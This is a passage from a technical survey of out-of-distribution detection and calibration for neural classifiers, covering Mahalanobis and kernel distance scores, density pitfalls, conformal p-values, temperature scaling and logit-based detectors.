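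Mahalanobis distance allows a class's cloud of points to be elongated. If class k is Gaussian with covariance Σ, minus half the squared distance equals log p(z | k) plus a constant. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) writes out the usual detection score, which uses only the distance to the nearest class mean. If the classes are equally common and share one Σ, minus half that squared distance equals the log of the overall density plus a constant, with an error of at most log K, or 2.3 for ten classes.

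Li and colleagues separate label uncertainty (which known class an input belongs to) from OOD uncertainty (whether the input comes from the training distribution at all). Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores reflect label uncertainty, using ImageNet photographs that several people had labeled. For almost all methods, the score had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the labelers' disagreement, but the Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with it. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this a strength, because such a score could complement a softmax probability.

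### Sums, widths and dimensions

The probabilities of classes that exclude each other can't add up to more than 1, but kernel scores can. With γ = ½, the three scores at c_2 are 1, 0.08 and 0.08, which add up to 1.16. At (1, 3) they add up to 0.14, and the remaining 0.86 isn't the probability of "none of these", because the same subtraction at c_2 gives −0.16. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't return a probability vector.

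The size of a kernel score also depends on γ. A squared distance of 4.5 scores 0.011 at γ = 1 and 0.64 at γ = 0.1. With ten classes, the outlier threshold of 0.1 that Hess and colleagues use would reject the input at γ = 1 and accept it at γ = 0.1. But changing γ doesn't change which of two inputs is closer to its nearest centroid, so the ranking of inputs by score stays the same.

A detection benchmark can't show whether a score is a probability, because metrics such as AUROC depend only on how the score ranks inputs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) proves that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such scores also have the same FPR95. For example, squaring a score that lies between 0 and 1 leaves its AUROC unchanged but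 turns a value of 0.8 into 0.64.

In high dimensions, even typical inputs have extremely small scores. For a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 512 directions, the squared distance from the mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An input at the average squared distance therefore has a score, exp(−½ × squared distance), of about 10^−111. Changing the squared distance by one standard deviation changes the exponent by 16 and the score by a factor of about 9 million.

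DUQ avoids such numbers by dividing the squared distance by the number of coordinates. This makes the score readable but weakens its link to the density. With 512 coordinates and σ = 0.1, the kernel is shaped like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.26 in each coordinate. That is far too wide to describe the density of features that vary by only 0.1.

The density of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highest at its mean, but almost all its points lie near a sphere around the mean, here with a radius of about 22.6. An input exactly at the mean would get the maximum score of 1, even though ordinary data almost never land there. Some researchers therefore test for typicality by rejecting inputs whose log density is unusually high or unusually low. They hoped to explain why generative models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

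Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this explanation. They argue that nobody would expect ever to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, so the true density of house numbers under it should be zero, and the models must have estimated it badly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, are less sure that the CIFAR-10 and house-number distributions don't overlap, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would give every possible image a positive density. Their own objection to density scores applies even if the estimate is perfect.

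### Low density in which coordinates?

Suppose one feature follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is 0.40 at 0 and 0.00013 at 4, so 4 looks like an outlier. If we replace each value with the share of the data below it, 0 becomes 0.5 and 4 becomes 0.99997. The old values can be recovered from the new ones, so no information is lost. But the new feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere in that range, and the second input no longer has an unusually low density.

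In general, an invertible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches the space there. Le Lan and Dinh prove that this allows almost any result. Let p be a positive density on a convex space, and let s be any continuous score that never falls below some positive number. Keep all the coordinates except the last, x_D, and replace that one by

∫ p(t) / s(t) dt, taken from 0 to x_D with the other coordinates fixed

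Stretching by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at x divides the density p(x) by that factor, so the new density is s(x). A suitable choice of s can give the outliers the highest density.

Le Lan and Dinh show that fixing the overall distribution of the features, for instance by training a network whose features always follow a standard Gaussian, isn't enough either. In two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible map can exchange the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

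These maps are contrived, but ordinary coordinates can mislead a detector too. Le Lan and Dinh describe an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels are rare, but they occupy only a thousandth of the color space that the black ones do, so the two groups have the same density. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001^−3, but the densities are equal only if it is 1/1001.) A density threshold would accept the white pixels and flag a few dark gray ones that a viewer would hardly notice.

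Distances also depend on the coordinates. Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear map once the means and covariance are recalculated, but a nonlinear map can change which of two inputs is further away. A classifier's features are the output of a nonlinear map trained to separate the classes.

The ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But using a ratio requires specifying the second density.

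### What Bayes' rule requires

Let π be the share of OOD inputs among everything the classifier receives, and p_out(z) the density of their features. By Bayes' rule,

P(in | z) = (1 − π)·p(z) / ((1 − π)·p(z) + π·p_out(z))

The training data can supply p(z), but they contain no information about π or p_out.

The feature vector (1, 3) from earlier has an overall density of 0.0077. If 1% of inputs are OOD and their features are spread evenly over a square with sides of 100, the probability that this input is in-distribution is 0.9999. If that 1% instead comes from a faulty camera whose images all land near (1, 3), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, the probability is 0.05. The input's density and its distance to every centroid are the same in both cases.

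Rejecting inputs with low density p(z) implicitly treats p_out as constant. If p_out is constant, P(in | z) increases with p(z), so both rank inputs identically. Bitterwolf and colleagues apply this to images and conclude that density scoring is equivalent to training a classifier to separate real images from uniform noise. They doubt that such a classifier would learn much about photographs of unknown objects.

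The base rate π matters just as much. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and 80% of OOD ones. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it flags 80 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so a flagged input has a 14% chance of being OOD. If half of the inputs are OOD, the chance is 94%. Mucsányi and colleagues, for example, test OOD detection on an equal mix. The mix doesn't affect the AUROC, but anyone who used such a test to estimate how often a flag is right would get a number far too high for a stream in which OOD inputs are rare.

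Other kinds of detector show the same effect. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize phishing and spam emails. It caught 99.5% of them and flagged 0.6% of legitimate emails. On a test set in which about half of the emails were phishing or spam, 99.4% of the flags were correct. When phishing and spam made up 2% of the emails, only 77.6% of the flags were correct.

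No score removes the need for assumptions about p_out. Zhang and colleagues prove that for practically any score computed from one input at a time, there are unfamiliar distributions on which it does no better than guessing. For example, suppose the familiar inputs form a round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions and the score is the distance to its mean. Rotating every point around the mean until all of them lie on a single ray produces a very different distribution with the same distances, so the AUROC is 0.5.

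*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows, however, that detection can be learned from familiar examples alone if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always separated by more than some known distance τ. In general, it isn't enough that the two never overlap. With the known gap, a detector can accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example, and enough examples will make its error arbitrarily small. Whether detection can be learned then doesn't depend on the base rate. This is probably the best theoretical case for distance-based detection, but it depends on a gap that the training data can't confirm, and it yields a yes-or-no rule without any probability.

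### Reading each score as one class against the rest

DUQ's loss function is a good defense against much of this. It applies binary cross-entropy to each kernel score, treating the score as the probability that the input belongs to class k. Binary cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If 70% of the training inputs with certain features belong to class k, a score of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61, while 0.5 and 0.9 have 0.69 and 0.76. Training therefore pushes each score towards p(k | z), whatever the width of the kernel or the number of dimensions. The model doesn't force the scores to add up to 1, but they would if they were all correct, because every training input belongs to exactly one class.

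On familiar data, a DUQ score can be a probability, but it is then the same class probability that an ideal softmax would give, which need not fall with distance. For example, two equally common classes might have a single feature with variance 1, centered at 0 for the first class and 4 for the second. At −3, the true probability of the first class is 0.999999998, because the second class is even further away, but a kernel with variance 1 around 0 gives 0.011. The loss penalizes this low score heavily, and DUQ can correct it by changing the extractor so that such inputs land closer to the centroid.

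The loss does not constrain the score where there are no training data. No training input is near (1, 1000), the example input used by van Amersfoort and colleagues, so there is no frequency for the score to match. A low score there results from the kernel's shape and how the extractor extrapolates. The gradient penalty may help, but the sum of a proper scoring rule and a penalty is generally no longer lowest at the true probabilities.

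A low score is also ambiguous. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on two overlapping Gaussian classes, it correctly gave low scores in the overlap. They note that DUQ has no formal way to distinguish this uncertainty from uncertainty about an input far from all centroids.

Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested a similar design with the score

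2 / (1 + exp(‖z − w_k‖))

for each class. (The paper prints a minus sign in the exponent, which would make the score rise with distance.) The score was a good guide to accuracy on corrupted images, but it was poor at detecting images from other datasets. Padhy and colleagues found that many familiar images which the network misclassified had the same low scores as the unfamiliar ones. That is what one would expect of an estimate of p(k | z), which should be low for a difficult familiar image.

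### Turning a distance into a p-value

Without a model of OOD data, one can still say how unusual a distance is among familiar inputs. Set aside n in-distribution examples that played no part in training or in choosing the centroids, and compute each one's distance score. For a new input, let

p = (1 + number of held-out examples at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 held-out images are at least as far from their nearest centroid as the new image is, the new image's conformal p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02.

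Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the guarantee: if the new input is in-distribution, then for every t between 0 and 1,

P(p ≤ t) ≤ t

The guarantee holds because a familiar input and the n held-out examples are exchangeable, so the input is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The guarantee doesn't require Gaussian features or even a useful score, and it is nearly exact if ties have probability zero. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the lower limit, which is t rounded down to a multiple of 1/(n + 1). With 999 held-out examples, a threshold of 0.05 flags exactly 5% of familiar inputs on average. With ten, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, so a threshold of 0.05 never flags any input.

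Only the rank matters, so γ has no effect, and neither does whether ordinary scores are near 0.6 or near 10^−111. A nonlinear change of coordinates can still alter the ranks, so the detector may flag different inputs, although the guarantee holds in either set of coordinates.

A p-value of 0.02 means that about 2% of familiar inputs are at least this far away, not that the input has a 2% chance of being familiar. Calculating that chance would again require π and p_out. The detector in the example above flags 5% of familiar inputs, so it could be one that flags every p-value up to 0.05, and its flags meant a 14% or a 94% chance of OOD depending on the base rate. Bista and colleagues warn against reading their p-values as the probability of phishing. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses 1 − p as an OOD score and describes higher values as a higher likelihood of being OOD.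 That may be fair as a ranking, but half of familiar inputs score above about 0.5, and one in twenty scores above 0.95.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches. Random numbers used as scores would give valid p-values and detect nothing. Bista and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a phishing detector, but it gave only ten different scores. Keeping false alarms below 1% therefore required a much stricter threshold, which cut the share of phishing and spam it caught from 88.7% to 56.4%.

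The 5% is an average over possible sets of held-out examples, but a user has only one set. According to Bates and colleagues, the share of familiar inputs flagged with a given set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where n is the number of held-out examples, t is the threshold, and ℓ is (n + 1)t rounded down. For 999 examples and t = 0.05, the standard deviation of this share is 0.7 percentage points. With only 100 examples and t = 0.1, there is a real chance that the detector flags more than 15% of familiar inputs. Bates and colleagues therefore construct larger p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of held-out sets. With 1,000 examples, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

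A user who tests many inputs together can get closer to the answer they want. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i·α/m, and flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the expected share of familiar inputs among those flagged is at most α. The procedure needs neither p_out nor a base rate, because it compares the number of small p-values in the batch with the number that familiar inputs alone would produce.

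The procedure needs plenty of held-out data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the number of held-out examples n is 999, and α is 0.1. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.001, and the procedure flags inputs with that p-value only if at least 100 inputs have it. About 10 familiar inputs will, so about 90 of the 100 OOD inputs would have to be further away than every held-out example. With 9,999 held-out examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, and only ten inputs need to have it.

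The procedure treats all inputs alike, even if OOD inputs are known to be more common at certain times or places. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, use this information by dividing each p-value by a weight that is larger where outliers seem more common. Unequal weights break the exchangeability that the usual proof needs, so the method pairs each new input with a held-out familiar one that gets the same weight, and uses the pairs to estimate how many flags are false. Their proof requires only that swapping the two members of a pair leaves the joint distribution unchanged when both are familiar.

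All these guarantees assume that familiar inputs still come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. For cases where the distribution has shifted, Bista and colleagues give a bound of t + ε on the fraction of familiar inputs flagged at threshold t. Here ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event. With a threshold of 0.01 and an ε of 0.05, the detector could flag up to 6% of familiar inputs instead of 1%.

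## What do distance scores do to calibration?

A conformal p-value measures how unusual an input is, but most users want to know how likely the network's answer is to be right. On familiar data, softmax confidence is much closer to that probability than a raw kernel score is. A small amount of held-out data can be enough to calibrate the kernel score. It's less clear whether distance improves the estimate when softmax confidence is already available.

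### Why softmax is nearly calibrated

Cross-entropy, like the binary version in DUQ, is a proper scoring rule, so training pushes the softmax probabilities towards the true ones. Part of this follows directly from the gradients. For a single training example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the bias b_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If no penalty acts on the biases, these derivatives sum to zero over the training set at a minimum of the loss. The average predicted probability of each class then equals that class's share of the training examples.

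But this concerns the training examples. A large network can classify nearly all of them correctly, so a confidence near 100% is accurate for them but too high for new inputs. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to a training loss of 0.0068, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99.3% for the true class. On 1,000 held-out images, the network's average confidence was 98.1%, but its accuracy was 92.4%.

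Temperature scaling corrects this with one number, the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. With β = 1/T, the derivative of one example's loss is

Σ_k p_k·s_k − s_y

where s_y is the logit of the true class. At the best T, the logit expected under the network's own probabilities therefore equals the logit of the true class, on average over the held-out set. The loss is convex in β, so a simple search finds the best value.

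Suppose a two-class classifier has a gap of 4 between its logits on one group of inputs, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but is right 93% of the time. A confidence of 0.93 requires a gap of log(0.93/0.07), or 2.59, so the temperature T that corrects this group is 4/2.59, or 1.55. If a second group has a gap of 1 and a confidence of 0.73 that matches its accuracy, the same T would lower that confidence to 0.66. No single temperature calibrates both groups, so the fitted value is a compromise.

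We can no longer assume that every network is overconfident. Gillis and Trappenberg say that newer networks are often better calibrated, based on a 2021 comparison in which vision transformers were both highly accurate and well calibrated. But Gogulapati's result shows that a small convolutional network trained in the ordinary way can still be overconfident in 2026. Temperature scaling remains hard to beat. Mucsányi and colleagues found that it sharply reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, although it did not improve how well the network ranked right answers above wrong ones.

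### What it costs to read a kernel score as a probability

Hess and colleagues report the average confidence and the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks before and after tailoring. The table shows confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Minus accuracy | Gauss-confidence | Minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, run 1 | 0.97 | +4.5 | 0.70 | −22.7 |
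| VGG16, run 2 | 0.97 | +4.0 | 0.78 | −15.1 |
| VGG16, run 3 | 0.97 | +4.2 | 0.81 | −12.0 |
| ResNet18, run 1 | 0.98 | +3.6 | 0.74 | −20.2 |
| ResNet18, run 2 | 0.98 | +3.2 | 0.76 | −18.8 |
| ResNet18, run 3 | 0.98 | +3.0 | 0.76 | −18.8 |

The softmax networks are overconfident by 3 to 4.5 points, and the Gauss networks are underconfident by 12 to 23.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy is only a lower bound on the ECE, because overconfidence on some inputs and underconfidence on others cancel in the averages but not in the ECE. If half the inputs have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 1 and are right 70% of the time, both averages are 0.8 but the ECE is 0.3. So the softmax networks' small gaps don't rule out a larger ECE.

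The softmax networks can't be much worse, though. In any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most (1 − accuracy) + (1 − confidence), so the ECE is at most the error rate plus the average shortfall from full confidence. This limit is 10.5 points (7.5 + 3) for the first VGG16 run and lower for the other softmax networks. Every Gauss network has an ECE of at least 12 points. Even allowing for rounding in the published averages, all six softmax networks were better calibrated than any Gauss network.

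Hess and colleagues call the lower confidence desirable because accuracy didn't fall with it. But a user who reads the score as the probability of a correct answer would send many images for unnecessary review. In the last ResNet18 run, scores averaged 0.76, so at most 84% of them can have been 0.9 or higher (0.76/0.9 = 0.84). A user who accepts only scores of at least 0.9 would have a person review at least 16% of the images. The network misclassified only 5.2%, so at least one image in ten would be reviewed even though the network had classified it correctly. The gap between confidence and accuracy is larger on MNIST, where scores averaged 0.56, since networks usually classify about 99% of those digits correctly.

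### Fitting accuracy to distance

Distances can still be useful. The Gauss-confidence is on the wrong scale because γ = 1 is unrelated to how often the network is right. We can correct this by measuring the network's accuracy at each distance d on held-out data and replacing d with that accuracy.

Isotonic regression does this while requiring only that accuracy never rise with distance. Suppose we sort 500 held-out images by distance into five groups of 100, and the network classifies 99, 97, 98, 90 and 60 of them correctly. The third group breaks the order, so the method merges it with the second. The repaired confidences are 0.99, 0.975, 0.975, 0.90 and 0.60, and their average equals the accuracy on the held-out images. Platt scaling, an alternative that needs less data, fits the smooth curve

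confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(a·d² − b))

with two numbers a and b. Either way, γ drops out of the result or merges into a.

Converting distance to confidence with a strictly decreasing function preserves the ranking of inputs, so the AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. Isotonic regression can change them slightly because it can give inputs at different distances the same score. Recalibration therefore can't turn a poor detector into a good one. It also can't separate two inputs at the same distance. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have variance 1 and centers 4 units apart. The midpoint between the centers is 2 units from the nearest center, and so is a point 2 units beyond either center, on the side away from the other class. The classifier is right half the time at the midpoint and practically always at the outer point, but any function of that distance gives both the same confidence.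 The confidence can therefore be perfectly calibrated on average and still be a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

The fit also holds only for data like the held-out data. In the example with five groups, suppose 100 familiar images and 300 X-rays later fall in the outermost group. The classifier gets 60 of the familiar images right and can't get any of the X-rays right, so accuracy in that group is 60 out of 400, or 15%, but the repaired confidence is still 0.60.

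Beyond the furthest held-out image, isotonic regression usually continues with its last value, so an input a million units away would also get 0.60. Confidence then stops falling with distance, which is the property that makes distance scores attractive. Platt scaling does fall to zero at such distances, but only because of the shape of its curve, since no held-out image lies that far out.

### Using distance to soften softmax

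One can use distance to adjust softmax confidence rather than replace it, lowering the confidence of inputs far from the training data. This may not help on familiar data. If the softmax probabilities were exactly right, the chance of a correct answer at z would be p_k whatever the density there, so the adjustment can help only if the errors in the probabilities depend on density.

*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that 504 public ImageNet models were more overconfident on inputs with few close neighbors, and that existing calibration methods didn't remove the difference. Expected calibration error (ECE) can be zero even when this difference exists. Suppose that every input has a confidence of 0.8, and that the classifier is right on 90% of the half in dense regions and 70% of the isolated half. Average accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is zero, although confidence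 is off by 0.1 in each half. The paper proposes a calibration error that takes proximity into account, and a method, ProCal, that uses proximity to correct confidence. ProCal needs a held-out set while the classifier is in use, to compute how isolated each new input is.

*Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023) combines the softmax with an estimate of the density of the features. In its simplest form, it multiplies every logit by the density at z, scaled to a maximum of 1. This never changes the predicted class. If the density falls toward zero faster than the logits grow, their products with the density also approach zero, and the probabilities approach 1/K.

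In the three-class example, the confidence at (10, 30) falls from 0.99995 to 0.33, as it should. At (1, 3), the scaled density is 0.12 and the confidence falls from 0.73 to 0.43. But if the classes are Gaussian with variance 1, 0.73 is the true probability at (1, 3), so the adjustment makes a correct confidence too low. Refitting the last layer with the density factor in place might correct part of this error. On real shifted data, Bui and Liu report better calibration than competing methods, results competitive with SNGP and ensembles, and faster predictions.

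A less drastic option is to let the temperature depend on distance and fit that relationship on held-out data. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) takes this general approach with density-aware calibration (DAC), which measures how close an input's nearest neighbors are in several hidden layers and combines this with an existing method such as temperature scaling. DAC preserves accuracy, and the paper reports consistently better calibration under distribution shift across many architectures, including large pretrained ones.

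Confidence far from the centroids depends on how fast the temperature grows with distance. With T = 1 + 0.5d, where d is the distance to the nearest centroid, the confidence in the three-class example is 0.61 at (1, 3) and 0.64 at (10, 30). Further out it levels off at 0.65, because the logit gaps and the temperature both grow linearly with distance. For confidence to approach 1/K, the temperature has to grow faster than the distance. A distance-dependent temperature can also change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so it can improve or worsen the ranking.

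### Calibration when the data shift

All the favorable results under shift described above come from the papers that introduced the methods. Independent evidence is more limited, especially for DUQ. Gillis and Trappenberg give DUQ, DDU and DUE a single calibration rating of medium to high, based on the same evidence as their OOD rating. They rate temperature scaling and similar corrections as effective only on familiar data, because a network calibrated on that data can remain confidently wrong after a shift.

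How serious that is depends on the dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the mildest level of corruption to test images and remeasured the ECE. On ImageNet it barely changed, and two methods became better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset on which they ran DUQ, the calibration of an ordinary softmax network got much worse. They suggest that ImageNet covers so many kinds of natural image that mildly corrupted images are less far from the training data. Their most severe corruptions cut accuracy on ImageNet to below 25%, yet the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis score.

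Postels and colleagues include DUQ in their comparison under shift, but what they call calibration also measures ranking. Besides the AUROC, they use a measure based on how accuracy rises when only the most certain predictions are kept, on which guessing scores about 0. On the simulated drives, SNGP scored 0.81 and DDU −0.04. A monotone map could improve the ECE but wouldn't change these figures, so recalibration couldn't have fixed DDU's density score there. The results don't measure how far DUQ's scores were from the true frequencies.

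### Does distance help to find mistakes?

Gogulapati tested this directly on familiar data. The distance was the root-mean-square difference between an image's features and the centroid of its predicted class, after rescaling each of the 512 features to a standard deviation of 1. The centroids came from 1,000 images not used in training. One logistic regression combined softmax confidence and entropy, and a second also included distance. Gogulapati used another 1,000 images to choose thresholds that guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among accepted answers.

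| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted | Errors in the 9,000 most trusted | Accepted with the 5% guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 283 | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 281 | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 | 62.0% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 286 | 80.6% |

Misclassified images were further from their centroid on average (0.71 against 0.56), so distance did carry information about errors. But adding it to the other two signals made the ranking worse, mostly among the most trusted answers. With only 250 images for choosing the threshold, the confidence scores could still meet the guarantee while accepting about 71% of the test images, but neither score that used distance could meet it.

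An ideal combination could ignore a useless signal, so the loss must come partly from the way the logistic regression combines the signals. Gogulapati suggests that most correct answers have a confidence very close to 1, where tiny differences still help to rank them, and that the distance term outweighs those differences, but this is untested. The combination with distance had a slightly lower ECE as an estimate of the chance of error (0.019 against 0.026), so calibration and ranking again moved in opposite directions, though the test set has too few errors for the difference in ECE to mean much.

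The experiment used one network, one training run and no shifted images. Gogulapati also stresses that the distance ignores correlations between features, and that nearest-neighbor or full Mahalanobis distances might do better. But Mucsányi and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis score on ImageNet and found that it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, so a more refined distance may not help.

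The network in *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compares features with one learned prototype per class. It had an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.027 for temperature scaling on an ordinary network. VOLTA is also a softmax classifier. It scales features and prototypes to length 1 and has no biases, so its probabilities are the distance form of softmax, with a learned temperature as the scale s. It also applies temperature scaling after training. Its calibration is therefore evidence for normalized features and a well-chosen temperature, not for raw distance scores.

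The comparison is also uneven, because VOLTA starts from features of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, while the other methods use a small convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10. The paper gives two ECE values for its full model, 0.010 in the main comparison and 0.024 in the tests that remove one component at a time. In those tests, a version with a fixed temperature reached 0.007.

A Mahalanobis score doesn't alter the class probabilities, so one could calibrate a network with temperature scaling and still use the score for OOD detection. Ray and Srivastava nevertheless see a fundamental trade-off between calibration and OOD detection, because the Mahalanobis score detected CIFAR-100 images better than VOLTA (an AUROC of 0.856 against 0.802) but had an ECE of 0.045.

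### Centroids among the softmax outputs

Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, report more encouraging results with a different kind of centroid. For each class, they average the softmax outputs of the correctly classified training images, rather than their features. If a new output is too far from the centroid of its predicted class, the system labels it "unknown" and passes it to a person. Their most cautious threshold for each class is the smallest distance at which a training image was misclassified.

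Tightening the threshold from 0.8 to 0.05 raised the number of right answers per wrong one from 64 to 632 for a small network on MNIST, with about 8% of the images deferred. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the number rose from 197 to 536, with about 1% deferred. The image counts match the training sets, so these figures are probably optimistic for new images. At the threshold of 0.05, the MNIST network still accepted 39% of handwritten letters and 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs converted to MNIST format. It also deferred 32% of digits from another collection, which it should have been able to read.

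Sikar and colleagues didn't compare their rule with a plain threshold on softmax confidence, and the two are nearly the same. Each centroid lies close to the output that gives its class a probability of 1 and the rest 0. With ten classes, an output that gives the predicted class probability p is between 1.05 × (1 − p) and 1.41 × (1 − p) away from that class's point, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine. A distance threshold of 0.05 therefore roughly means requiring a confidence of 0.95 to 0.97.

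Measuring distance after the softmax also can't recover information the softmax has removed. In the three-class example, the softmax output for the distant feature vector (10, 30) is only about 0.00006 from the point representing complete certainty, so the rule would accept it.

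## How well do distances to class means detect unfamiliar inputs?

A detector can use the logits or the feature vector to keep some of the information that softmax removes. Most such detectors are post-hoc, meaning that engineers can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

### Six scores from one network

Six scores appear in almost every recent comparison. With signs chosen so that a higher score means a more familiar input, they are:

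- Maximum softmax probability: max_k p_k, the softmax confidence.
- Maximum logit: max_k s_k.
- Energy score: log Σ_k exp(s_k), the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by.
- Mahalanobis score: −min_k MD_k(z), where MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_k) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class k. The matrix Σ is the within-class covariance.
- Relative Mahalanobis score: −min_k [MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)], where MD_0 is the squared distance to the mean of all training features, measured with the covariance of all training features around that one mean.
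- Nearest-neighbor score: minus the distance from z/‖z‖ to its k-th nearest neighbor among the training features, which also have their length scaled to 1. Here k counts neighbors, not classes.

Softmax confidence, the maximum logit and the energy score use only the logits, and one equation connects them:

log(softmax confidence) = maximum logit − energy score

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) explains why softmax confidence is a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs. The log of softmax confidence is the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

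*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends the maximum logit for classifiers with many classes. Suppose a photograph of a known dog gives logits of 10, 10 and 0 because two breeds look alike, and an unfamiliar photograph gives 3, 0 and 0. Softmax confidence is 0.50 for the dog and 0.91 for the unfamiliar photograph, but the maximum logit is correctly higher for the dog, at 10 versus 3.

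Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the maximum logit leaves out the other classes' logits. They propose LogitGap, which is the average difference between the top logit and each of the others. They prove that LogitGap accepts no more unfamiliar inputs than softmax confidence does, but only when the softmax temperature is above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet, that threshold is 1,998. At such high temperatures, the two scores rank inputs almost identically.

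Adding the same vector to every weight vector leaves all softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the maximum logit and the energy score. In the three-class example, the original weight vectors give a maximum logit of 2 at (1, 1) and 1.5 at c_2. Using the centroids as weight vectors gives the same classifier, but the values become 2 and 2.5, so c_2 now has the higher maximum logit. In practice, weight decay determines the shared vector, because it makes the weight vectors sum to zero at a minimum of the loss.

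The table uses the centroids as weight vectors and gives each class a variance of 1, so Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance.

| Feature vector | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score | Mahalanobis score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.5, 1.5), which is c_2 | 0.86 | 2.5 | 2.65 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0 | 1.10 | −2.5 |
| (1, 3) | 0.73 | 4 | 4.31 | −4.5 |
| (10, 30) | 0.99995 | 40 | 40.00 | −922.5 |

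Replacing softmax confidence with the maximum logit or the energy score doesn't help at (10, 30), which still gets the highest score of the four. The Mahalanobis score is the only one that puts it last. Expanding the squared distance shows why:

−½ MD_k(z) = (w_k·z + b_k) − ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z

The expression in brackets is the logit, with the weights and biases that the Gaussian reading of softmax gives for equally common classes. The last term cancels in the softmax. A linear layer does not compute it, so the maximum logit and the energy score lack it too. The Mahalanobis score therefore uses the same Gaussian model as softmax but keeps the density, which falls as the squared distance grows.

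*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian model and compares each input with individual training examples. It scales all the vectors to length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. The score therefore depends only on direction and is the same for (1, 3) and (10, 30).

### Distances that add up too much

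*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Mahalanobis score in 2018. The paper first checked that the class means describe the classifier well. With a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, choosing the class whose mean was closest to the input in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer.

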